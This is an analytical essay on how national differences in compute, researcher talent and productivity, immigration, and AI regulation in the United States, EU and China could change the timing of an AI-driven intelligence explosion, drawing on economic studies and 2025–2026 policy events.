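The compute gap when the takeoff period begins also depends on how fast each country's compute grows. If two countries started level and one doubled its compute every six months while the other doubled every year, the first would have five times as much after 28 months.

Something similar holds for the years before a takeoff, according to a different kind of model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves researchers out altogether. It makes the improvement of algorithms depend on how much compute goes into experiments, E, and on how good the algorithms, A, already are, since further ideas may be harder to find:

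improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing by A shows that the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of compute. A country that always had a fifth of the leader's compute would improve its algorithms at the leader's rate and stay a constant time behind. A country whose compute grew half as fast would improve its algorithms half as fast, and the gap would keep widening. The paper ignores researchers partly to keep the mathematics simple, so its model is best read as an extreme case.

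### How much does extra compute or talent buy?

Gan assumed that ε is 0.5 and did not estimate it. In its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project assumes, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times the compute for experiments gives about 2.5 times the research effort, which corresponds to an ε of 0.40. If the pace were proportional to compute, ε would be 1.

A country with a fifth of the leader's compute would take 26.9 months if ε were 0.40 and 31.0 months if it were 1, with the leader still taking 18. So the result is not very sensitive to ε, which Gan had to guess. A higher elasticity makes a shortage of chips more harmful at first, but makes growth in the country's own stock more helpful later.

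Talent is harder to place in Gan's model because a single term, φ(F), covers both human and AI researchers. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project considered whether China's many scientists could make up for its lack of chips. Its forecasters modelled AI that enlarged the pool of research talent a thousandfold, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers. In their model, progress became only 25 times as fast, because the workers had to share the same compute to test their ideas. The group added that OpenAI was spending six times as much on compute as on staff, and concluded that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make very little difference.

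The group's own figures suggest that a difference in talent would have a noticeable effect. If each doubling of talent contributed equally to the 25-fold speed-up, the elasticity of progress with respect to talent would be about 0.47, and four times the talent would make progress 1.9 times as fast. The group later estimated that a fivefold shortage of compute divides research effort by 1.9, so the two effects would cancel out.

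That comparison somewhat overstates the importance of talent. Some of the 25-fold gain came from the quality of the AI workers rather than their number, and the figures for talent and compute come from two different models. Researchers also cannot replace the chips that train and run the finished system. But if the number of researchers matters even half as much as the comparison suggests, a country short of chips could partly compensate with more researchers in the search for better methods.

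### Can researchers and chips replace each other?

The elasticity of substitution is the usual measure of how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, a laboratory with few chips can do nearly as well by using more researchers to choose better experiments and design them more carefully. When it is below 1, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of leading AI companies.

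Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily compute can replace researchers by looking at how AI companies responded to prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes.

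Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated the elasticity, counting experiments close to the size of the best current models instead of raw compute. Researchers may need experiments that large because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The best models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. The new estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

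So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions depending on whether small experiments are good enough, which the data can't settle. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu applied one reported ratio to every company in every year: OpenAI's research compute in 2024 reportedly cost a third as much as its training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

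The higher estimate, 2.58, is shaky too. It fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices another way. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold, which is the value that matters most in their theory.

If researchers can easily substitute for compute (a high elasticity), a country with fewer chips can compensate by hiring more people, as long as people do the research. This would help much less once AI does the research, because AI researchers also run on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a company can run is proportional to its compute. A country with a fifth of the compute therefore has a fifth of the chips for experiments and, with equally efficient software, a fifth of the AI researchers. Its research effort is then a fifth as large, whether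 or not the two inputs are substitutes. Human researchers could make up some of the difference at first, but their contribution would shrink as the AI workforce grew.

If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, a country with smaller models needs experiments near the size of its own best model, so it can run as many of them as the leader can. It could improve its small models as quickly as the leader improves its large ones, but it could not test ideas that only work on larger models it has not yet built.

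### If better software is enough

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know the elasticity because it bears on whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, where AI keeps improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. If compute and researchers are substitutes, progress accelerates as long as the gain from extra AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If they are complements, the fixed number of chips limits research effort, and an explosion is possible only if ideas get rapidly easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

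Neither condition includes the amount of compute, so in this model a country with few chips could have a software-only explosion if the leader could. It would take longer.

Evidence on whether the process would accelerate is indirect. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which suggests that the feedback could sustain itself. Forethought therefore thinks such an explosion is likely enough to plan for. But researchers also had far more compute for experiments over the same years, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

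AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected abundant AI labour to get more out of a fixed stock of chips through better experimental design, fewer hidden bugs, smaller experiments, and stopping failed runs early. They thought progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports their view with a thought experiment about a laboratory that has the same total compute as today's laboratories but far fewer researchers and much less time to think. Anyone who expects it to discover much less than today's laboratories should also expect a laboratory with the same compute and a huge, very fast AI workforce to discover much more.

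Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason for caution unrelated to chips. No number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody must find, install and test each improvement before the next round can begin. If these delays set the pace, a country with a fifth of the chips is slowed less than the formula suggests, because its delays are no longer than the leader's.

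Suppose the software-only explosion does happen and takes the leader three months. Gan's formula, with the same elasticity, gives 6.1 months for a country with a fifth of the compute. That is about twice as long, because there is hardly any time for new chips to arrive, but the delay is only about three months. Slower growth in the country's chip supply would add about two weeks. Export controls that cut off new chips would therefore do very little once the explosion had begun, and their effect would come from the gap in compute they had created beforehand.

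The gap in chips would also be small compared with the gains from software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, after AI takes over AI research, software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient before it approached its limits. A tenfold shortage of chips would cancel only a tenfold gain in efficiency. The poorer country would reach each level of capability later, but it could go well beyond the leader's starting point without buying more chips. Once both countries' software was near its limits, the country with more chips would regain the lead and keep it unless the other built more.

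The explosion might also stall partway. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the fastest simulated takeoffs usually come from improvements in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, so it matters most where chips are scarce. But if ideas become harder to find faster than taste improves, the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more compute.

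One of the group's forecasters used the model to estimate a 43 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of fully automated programming. He raised this to 60 per cent on his own judgement, partly because companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. That left a 40 per cent chance of a longer takeoff, in which a country whose compute doubled only once a year would fall years behind the leader, even if it had started level.

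## Are AI researchers more productive in some countries than in others?

The formula for a country with fewer chips assumed that its researchers were as productive as those in the leading country. If the same person would discover less in Beijing or Paris than in San Francisco, moving the research would cause a longer delay than the difference in chips alone would.

Place might matter for several reasons. Researchers learn from nearby colleagues, including about failed experiments that nobody writes up. Money buys equipment, assistants and time. In the Japanese weather-forecasting group that lost almost a dozen students to American universities, many students had been working part-time as tutors because research funds were so short, according to Yang. Being able to leave an unpromising project for a better one also helps. California has long refused to enforce most agreements that stop employees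 from joining a competitor, whereas Chinese law lets such agreements last two years. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to bind some of its British staff for up to a year.

But a successful place would look productive even if it didn't make researchers more productive, because the most able people tend to go there. In *Attracting Talent*, Grogger and Hanson found this kind of selection among foreigners who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 1960 and 2008. About 77 per cent planned to stay in the United States, and those with more educated parents and more success in winning fellowships were more likely to stay.

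If researchers in the United States are more productive only because the country attracts better ones, a researcher who moves from there to Toronto will be just as productive, and the world will lose nothing. But if working in the United States makes researchers more productive, the move will delay or prevent some of that researcher's future discoveries.

### Mathematics olympiad medallists

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, measures their ability before they choose where to work. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) followed about 2,200 people who won medals between 1981 and 2000. It compared medallists who later worked in the United States with medallists from the same country who had the same score in the same year but stayed at home.

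The migrants to the United States produced about five times as much mathematics as those who stayed at home, measured by citations to their publications. About 6 per cent of the migrants spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a high honour, compared with 0.8 per cent of those who stayed.

Migrants to the United States had a much smaller advantage over people who migrated elsewhere than over those who stayed at home. Migrants to Britain produced 2.8 times as much as those who stayed at home, and migrants to other countries 3.2 times as much. Migrants to the United States therefore produced 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as other migrants. The published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023), gives the advantage over migrants to other countries as "up to six times" in its abstract. In the working paper, the sixfold figure is for congress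 invitations and compares migrants to the United States with people who never left home.

Selection could explain part of even the smaller gap. Two people with the same score at seventeen may differ greatly in ambition at twenty-five, and universities know much more about applicants than their olympiad results. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also could trace only 55 per cent of the medallists and assumed that the rest still lived in their home countries. They therefore count a medallist who left mathematics and could not be traced as an unproductive person who stayed at home, which probably exaggerates the benefit of moving. However, the published version attributes most of the gap to differences among academics, and a smaller part to migrants being more likely to enter academia.

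The working paper also estimates that if every olympiad participant who dreamed of studying in the United States could do so, each future cohort would produce 42 per cent more science. The estimate assumes that migration causes the whole difference in output, so the true gain is probably smaller. But there is other evidence that talented people miss out because of the country they come from. The IMF (2021) reported that olympiad participants from low-income countries later published 34 per cent fewer mathematics papers than equally talented participants from rich ones.

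### Scientists who had to leave

A visa rule gives a fairer test. Foreign students on Fulbright scholarships, which the US government funds, must usually spend two years abroad after their studies before they can get a work visa. *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) compared them with foreign students who were free to stay. Kahn and MacGarvie's 2008 draft matched 223 Fulbright scientists with 223 others from the same university departments, and where possible with the same supervisor. The Fulbright scientists spent 78 per cent of the following years outside the United States, compared with 33 per cent for the others. The visa rule, rather than the scientists' ability, caused most of that difference.

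In a country in the middle of the world income distribution, scientists published 57 per cent fewer papers than they would have in the United States. In a country richer than 90 per cent of others, they published 8 per cent fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published version concludes that scientists in the richest countries can expect to be as productive as they would be in the United States. The draft did find two disadvantages for scientists in rich countries outside the United States. They collaborated less with Americans, and they were less often the last author on a paper, who in most sciences runs the laboratory and raises the money.

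The study covered so few scientists that it could have missed a moderate loss. It is still the best guide to what would happen if an AI company moved people from California to London, Zurich or Toronto, because it deals with selection much better than the medallist study and separates rich countries from poor ones.

China is harder to judge because these scientists graduated in the 1990s and early 2000s, when it was much poorer. A country's income probably matters mainly because it pays for laboratories and research jobs, and China has since spent heavily on both. Its Young Thousand Talents programme gives young scientists working abroad generous funding to return. According to SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, those who returned published 27 per cent more papers than peers who stayed abroad,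 and 144 per cent more as last author. Their lead was considerably smaller after adjusting for funding and team size. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) reports that the researchers also credit money and larger teams.

People who accept such an offer may expect to do unusually well in China, so the gain would not apply to everyone. But the result fits the Fulbright study. Scientists seem to do good work wherever they have adequate funding, and a government can change funding within a few years.

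Inventors who move between Europe and the United States also become more productive, whichever way they go. Prato (2025), in *The Global Race for Talent*, matched migrants with similar inventors who stayed at home. The migrants' patent applications rose by about 33 per cent after the move. Europeans who went to America gained 0.61 applications a year, while Americans who went to Europe gained 0.87. If being in America made inventors more productive, those who left should have become less productive. The migrants probably moved because they found jobs that suited them, and Prato does not present the increase as a causal effect of migration.

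The colleagues these inventors left behind also patented more. Their applications rose by 16 per cent a year after the inventor emigrated, perhaps because the migrant kept working with them and passed on what he or she had learned.

### Do large clusters make people more inventive?

Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. If researchers are more productive there because so many others are nearby, scattering them would slow progress even if they all moved to rich countries.

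The best-known estimate comes from a 2021 study by the economist Enrico Moretti. He used American patents from 1971 to 2007 to track how inventors' output changed with the size of their cluster, meaning the number of inventors in the same city and field. Doubling the size of a cluster was associated with about 5 per cent more patents per inventor, and a tenfold increase with about 17 per cent more. Moretti calculated that the United States would produce about 11 per cent fewer patents a year if its inventors were spread evenly across cities.

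Following the same person over time controls for lasting differences in ability, but people might still move to Silicon Valley just as their careers are taking off, or a local subsidy might both attract inventors and pay for their patents. Moretti used two further tests to rule out these explanations, but Wiebe (2026) showed in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* that both had serious errors. The journal that published Moretti's paper accepted Wiebe's comment for publication.

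One test was meant to show how moving affected inventors, but it did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving. Wiebe corrected this and found no effect. The other test used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to predict local growth. A coding error made it subtract one city's figures from another's instead of comparing the same city in two years, and the corrected result was not statistically significant. Wiebe notes that the data misclassify some moves, which could hide a real effect.

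The estimate of 11 per cent is also in doubt. In the blog post *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe explains that increasing a cluster's size helped much more if it was already large, which would roughly triple the national loss from making clusters equal in size. But patents from larger clusters received fewer citations each, and allowing for this brought the loss back to about Moretti's figure. Neither correction matters if cluster size doesn't cause patenting.

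None of the ten problems that Wiebe lists concerns Moretti's evidence from Rochester, New York, the home city of Kodak. After digital photography ruined Kodak, the number of inventors in Rochester fell by about half. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak then produced about 21 per cent fewer patents than similar inventors elsewhere. That drop is much larger than the roughly 5 per cent that Moretti's main estimate predicts when a cluster halves in size. A city that loses its main employer has many other troubles, some of which probably also reduced patenting.

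There is stronger evidence that a talented newcomer helps the people nearby. In *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) used differences in state income tax to predict where the most productive 5 per cent of American inventors would move between 1977 and 2009. This helps isolate the newcomers' effect, because a tax rise in Illinois may send inventors to California but has little direct effect on how inventive Californians are. Each extra arrival raised local patenting by 6 per cent. The gain was 4 per cent among local inventors who had never shared an employer or a patent with the newcomer, so some knowledge spread outside companies.

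A gain of 6 per cent in patenting for each top inventor who arrives can't apply to the largest clusters. One area received 81 in a single year, which would have raised its patenting nearly sixfold. The average area received one every two or three years, so the result is better evidence of what a small research centre would gain from a star researcher than of what San Francisco would lose if one left.

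Any benefit from having colleagues nearby also isn't tied to one country. If the best AI researchers all moved from San Francisco to London, they would take the cluster with them. If they scattered to places with a tenth as many AI researchers, Moretti's original estimate implies that each would produce about 14 per cent less. Wiebe's corrected tests, however, found no reliable loss.

All these studies count papers or patents, but leading AI companies publish few of their best methods. Researchers at such a company depend mostly on its staff and machines. A DeepMind researcher in London can use Google's chips and read its internal results, while a professor at a nearby university cannot. An AI researcher's productivity may therefore depend more on employer than on country.

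### Where AI researchers train and work

China trains more of the world's leading AI researchers than the United States does, but it has employed fewer of them. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had accepted. In 2022, 47 per cent of them had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. That year 28 per cent worked in China and 42 per cent in the United States, compared with 11 per cent and 59 per cent in 2019.

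Most of the change came from new researchers who trained and stayed in China, since few established researchers returned from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab that year, all eleven new recruits it named were immigrants, seven of them from China.

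The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with a fall of 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to Stanford's AI Index, as summarised in Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). These figures imply that the flow had already fallen by about 45 per cent before the last year. American companies still have the people who came earlier, so the effect on their research will build up slowly.

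Chinese graduates of American universities are also somewhat less likely to stay in the United States than they used to be. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that more than nine in ten of those who earned science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still there five years later. For more recent graduates, the share was about 83 per cent in 2023.

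China needs these returners less than it once did. Most of DeepSeek's researchers had no experience abroad, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Other companies rely more on leaders trained abroad. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. DeepSeek shows that a team trained mostly in China can build models only months behind the frontier, though DeepSeek had American models to learn from.

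### Visas and science funding

The $100,000 fee of September 2025 applied to new H-1B visas, the main kind for skilled workers. Guidance issued the next month exempted people already in the United States who were changing from a student visa, so the fee fell mainly on employers recruiting from abroad. Universities and start-ups can less easily afford it than companies that pay their best researchers millions of dollars a year. In early 2026 the government also began to favour better-paid applicants in the visa lottery, which should help AI companies at the expense of other employers.

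American universities also enrolled about 17 per cent fewer new international students in autumn 2025 than a year before, according to the Institute of International Education. In the medallists' survey, money was a much more common reason than the immigration climate for not applying to American universities. But that survey dates from 2019, and students may now worry more about visas.

Science funding in the United States has been unstable. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research in computing, cancelled more than a thousand grants. The White House proposed cutting the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress preserved most of the funding.

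These changes will have little effect on the most advanced AI research for several years. Companies pay for nearly all of the largest AI projects, and a student who began a doctorate in 2025 will probably not finish until about 2030. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, most of the students America has just turned away would have become researchers too late to affect it. If that happens in the 2040s, they would have been senior researchers by then.

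### When AI does more of the research

The AI Futures Project doubts that national differences in talent will matter much. China has four times the population of the United States and produces twice as many science and engineering PhDs, but the United States recruits from all over the world, and the group isn't sure which country has the stronger talent pool. A shortage of chips also limits what extra human researchers can achieve, and it will limit how many AIs can do research. Immigration rules don't apply to these AIs, which work equally well in a data centre in Texas or Norway.

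The usual reply is that somebody still has to decide what to try. A good choice can save months of computing, and companies seem to value a few people's judgement very highly. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Anthropic estimates that its model leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, so people still lead most of it.

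A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the pace of discovery varies with the square root of research labour, and that people contribute a share h of that labour, with AI doing the rest. If people in another country produce a fraction q of what they would in the United States, work that takes 24 months in America takes

months = 24 / q^(h/2)

The table takes q from the Fulbright scientists' results, so it covers people who moved and assumes they have the same chips in both places.

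| Where the researchers work | People contribute all the labour | Three-quarters | One-tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country (q = 0.92) | 25.0 months | 24.8 months | 24.1 months |
| Middle-income country (q = 0.43) | 36.6 months | 32.9 months | 25.0 months |

The calculation probably overstates the delay, because some progress comes from buying more chips. Moving all the research to another rich country would delay a singularity by about a month. Moving it to a country that supported its scientists poorly could delay it by a year, but only if people were still doing nearly all the work.

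The reply about judgement is therefore right for now, but it becomes weaker as models also take over choosing experiments. A country that wants to benefit from attracting better researchers has to attract them before that happens, while they can still affect how soon AI can replace them.

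## Do national laws and government aims change the pace?

A company that moved its research abroad would come under a different government, which might demand more safety tests, forbid some projects or want AI for other purposes. Some rules apply to developing a model and others to releasing or using it. The difference matters for the date of a singularity because AI could take over AI research inside a company that was not allowed to sell the model. A limit on training would slow that research directly, while a ban on using AI to select job applicants would slow it only by reducing the income that pays for chips.

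Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers whether companies would release AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release.

As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China have no general limit on how capable a model a company may train. Most of their rules apply when a company releases a model or afterwards.

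| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | No federal limit; companies have promised internal controls and audits | Testing, documentation and security duties for the largest models | No general limit; state-funded data centres must use Chinese chips |
| Release | Officially voluntary government review of up to 30 days | Regulators can restrict or withdraw a model | Security assessment and registration before a public launch |
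| Use | Mostly state laws | Rules for "high-risk" uses, postponed by 16 months | Rules on content and labelling |
| Main cost to a developer | Delay and uncertainty | Compliance work and possible fines | Delay, filtering and weaker chips |

### American rules

The main federal measure is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences for developing or releasing models.

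In practice the government was already acting more forcefully. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took two new models offline in June, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use one of them. OpenAI agreed to offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

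These actions delayed sales but did not necessarily slow research. The review that followed might slow it. The government agreed on the details of the review with the companies in August but did not publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that during the 30-day review a model would be held in a high-security environment, where even the developer's employees would have limited access to it.

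Suppose a new model lets researchers work 25 per cent faster than the old one. If they have to use the old one for another 30 days, they lose about 6 days of progress. If the new model would have doubled their pace, they lose 15. A company that submitted six models during an 18-month takeoff period would therefore finish between five weeks and three months late. The delay would probably be shorter, because the government wants models that are nearly ready for launch, and staff would have used them before then.

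The White House Accord of 29 September is a much lighter burden on developers. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that it has four voluntary steps, including internal controls, an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. The companies were already doing some of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

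The accord had no dates until December. The six companies have now agreed to hire their auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing. None of the steps limits training, so compliance mostly requires fees and staff time. A company can give up more through its own caution. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

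### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A company whose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train must normally test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, whose turnover was about $400 billion in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

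The EU AI Act covers any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it trains them. A French company that moved its researchers to California would still be covered unless it also gave up its European customers. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and it is unclear how far its duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

Other parts of the act cover high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and education. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the EU has postponed its rules for these uses by 16 months, although new transparency rules took effect in August. The high-risk rules mostly burden businesses that use AI, and would affect a frontier developer mainly through lost sales.

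China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. Before a public launch, the developer must usually pass a security assessment and register the model, and it must keep the model from producing political content that the government forbids. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. It announced the next version less than two months later, so research had evidently continued during the delay.

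The Chinese rule that most affects AI development restricts hardware. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. This helps Huawei, but for now it leaves researchers in those data centres with slower chips and worse software.

### Permission to build data centres

Local governments can slow research without passing a law on AI, by refusing data centres permission or a grid connection. Data Center Watch, an American research project, counted $98 billion of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. In Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of all electricity, the grid operator stopped accepting new ones around Dublin and expected to keep refusing them until 2028. China's national government steers data centres towards western regions with spare power, which is one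 reason Huawei built at Horinger.

Trump said in September that AI companies had agreed to give more money to local schools or help lower energy costs where they build. He suggested that data centres would have to go overseas if the opposition continued. An American company could still use them there, so it would mainly lose the time it took to start again elsewhere. Refusals have little effect on the date of a singularity unless they become very common. If they left a company with 10 per cent less research compute than it would otherwise have had, an 18-month takeoff period would be about two and a half weeks longer, according to Gan's formula.

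### Do safety rules cost the United States its lead?

In November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. All three would make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report alarming results to the government.

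Alexander based his estimate on two nonprofits that already did such tests, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. OpenAI's next major model would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that cost. People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the true cost of the tests about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the rules that campaigners were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

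Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China. If training cost 2 per cent more, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large. Training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, so the difference is about five days' growth. He compared this with selling advanced chips to China, which could cut the American advantage to about twofold.

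He also thought safety rules might increase the American lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Moderate rules might also prevent an accident that would lead a frightened government to impose much harsher ones.

Alexander accepted that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such costs. By Gan's formula, a rule that made research compute 10 per cent more expensive would add about 16 days to an 18-month takeoff period. Ten such rules would double the price, which would halve the compute a company can afford and add about four months, using up much of a six-month lead.

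A better objection is that the rules that cause the longest delays may have little to do with money. A budget for tests doesn't account for delays when officials can hold back a model for as long as they like. The June 2026 directive that took Anthropic's two models offline was compulsory, separate from the voluntary review in the executive order, and kept both models from customers for two weeks. If officials did the same to models that researchers were using to build the next ones, the delay could quickly exceed Alexander's five days.

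Campaigners and politicians have also asked for more than he expected. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress. All would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would also let federal officials limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much compute and other resources go into them. Officials could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let them ban fully automated research.

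A strict limit of this kind could delay an intelligence explosion for as long as it lasted, and no compute advantage would make up for it. But it would be hard to write. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. The limit might also come too late. The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt work almost immediately after it became law, but most of its provisions would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it in early 2027, those provisions would take effect in the second half of 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher.

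Alexander's estimate is therefore convincing for the rules he priced, which are similar to most rules now in force. It cannot be extended to officials' powers to delay or forbid the research.

### Why Europe has few frontier laboratories

The timing of the EU's AI Act is evidence against the common claim that regulation caused Europe's shortage of frontier AI companies. The Act became law in August 2024 and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, when American companies had already led the field for years. Britain left the EU in 2020, but it released one notable model in 2025, the same number as France. China released 30, although it censors its models and its government can punish technology companies at will.

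Money explains the pattern better. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness put the EU's share of global venture capital at 5 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for China. Mistral, the leading French AI company, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, one of the largest investments in a European AI company up to then. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion round earlier that year. Google bought DeepMind, a British company founded in 2010, for a reported £400 million in 2014, and could then give it far more compute than a London start-up could have bought.

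The size of the home market matters less than it seems, because AI companies sell their services worldwide. The EU has about 450 million people, more than the United States, but no equivalent of Google, Microsoft or Amazon, whose older businesses earn enough to pay for huge data centres. Europe's languages, stock markets and business laws also remain more divided than America's, which makes it harder for a company to become that large.

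Law may be one reason investors hold back. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. So regulation probably made a shortage of capital somewhat worse, but repealing the AI Act would not by itself create a European company like Google.

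### What China's government wants from AI

Research on AGI could go slowly in a country whose government wanted something else, even if no law prohibited it. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, from factories and hospitals to schools and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI.

In official documents, China's government mostly emphasises applying AI over building more capable models. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. The "AI Plus" plan, published that August, set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent of the relevant market by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It set no comparable target for the capability of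 the best model. The government's new venture capital fund of about $138 billion gives priority to robots and other physical uses of AI.

Alexander described Chinese policy as a plan to follow closely behind America. China would accept models a year or two behind America's for about ten years while it built its chip industry, and would try to win by putting AI into drones, robots and factories sooner. He argued that a government that expected superintelligence could hardly be so relaxed about coming second.

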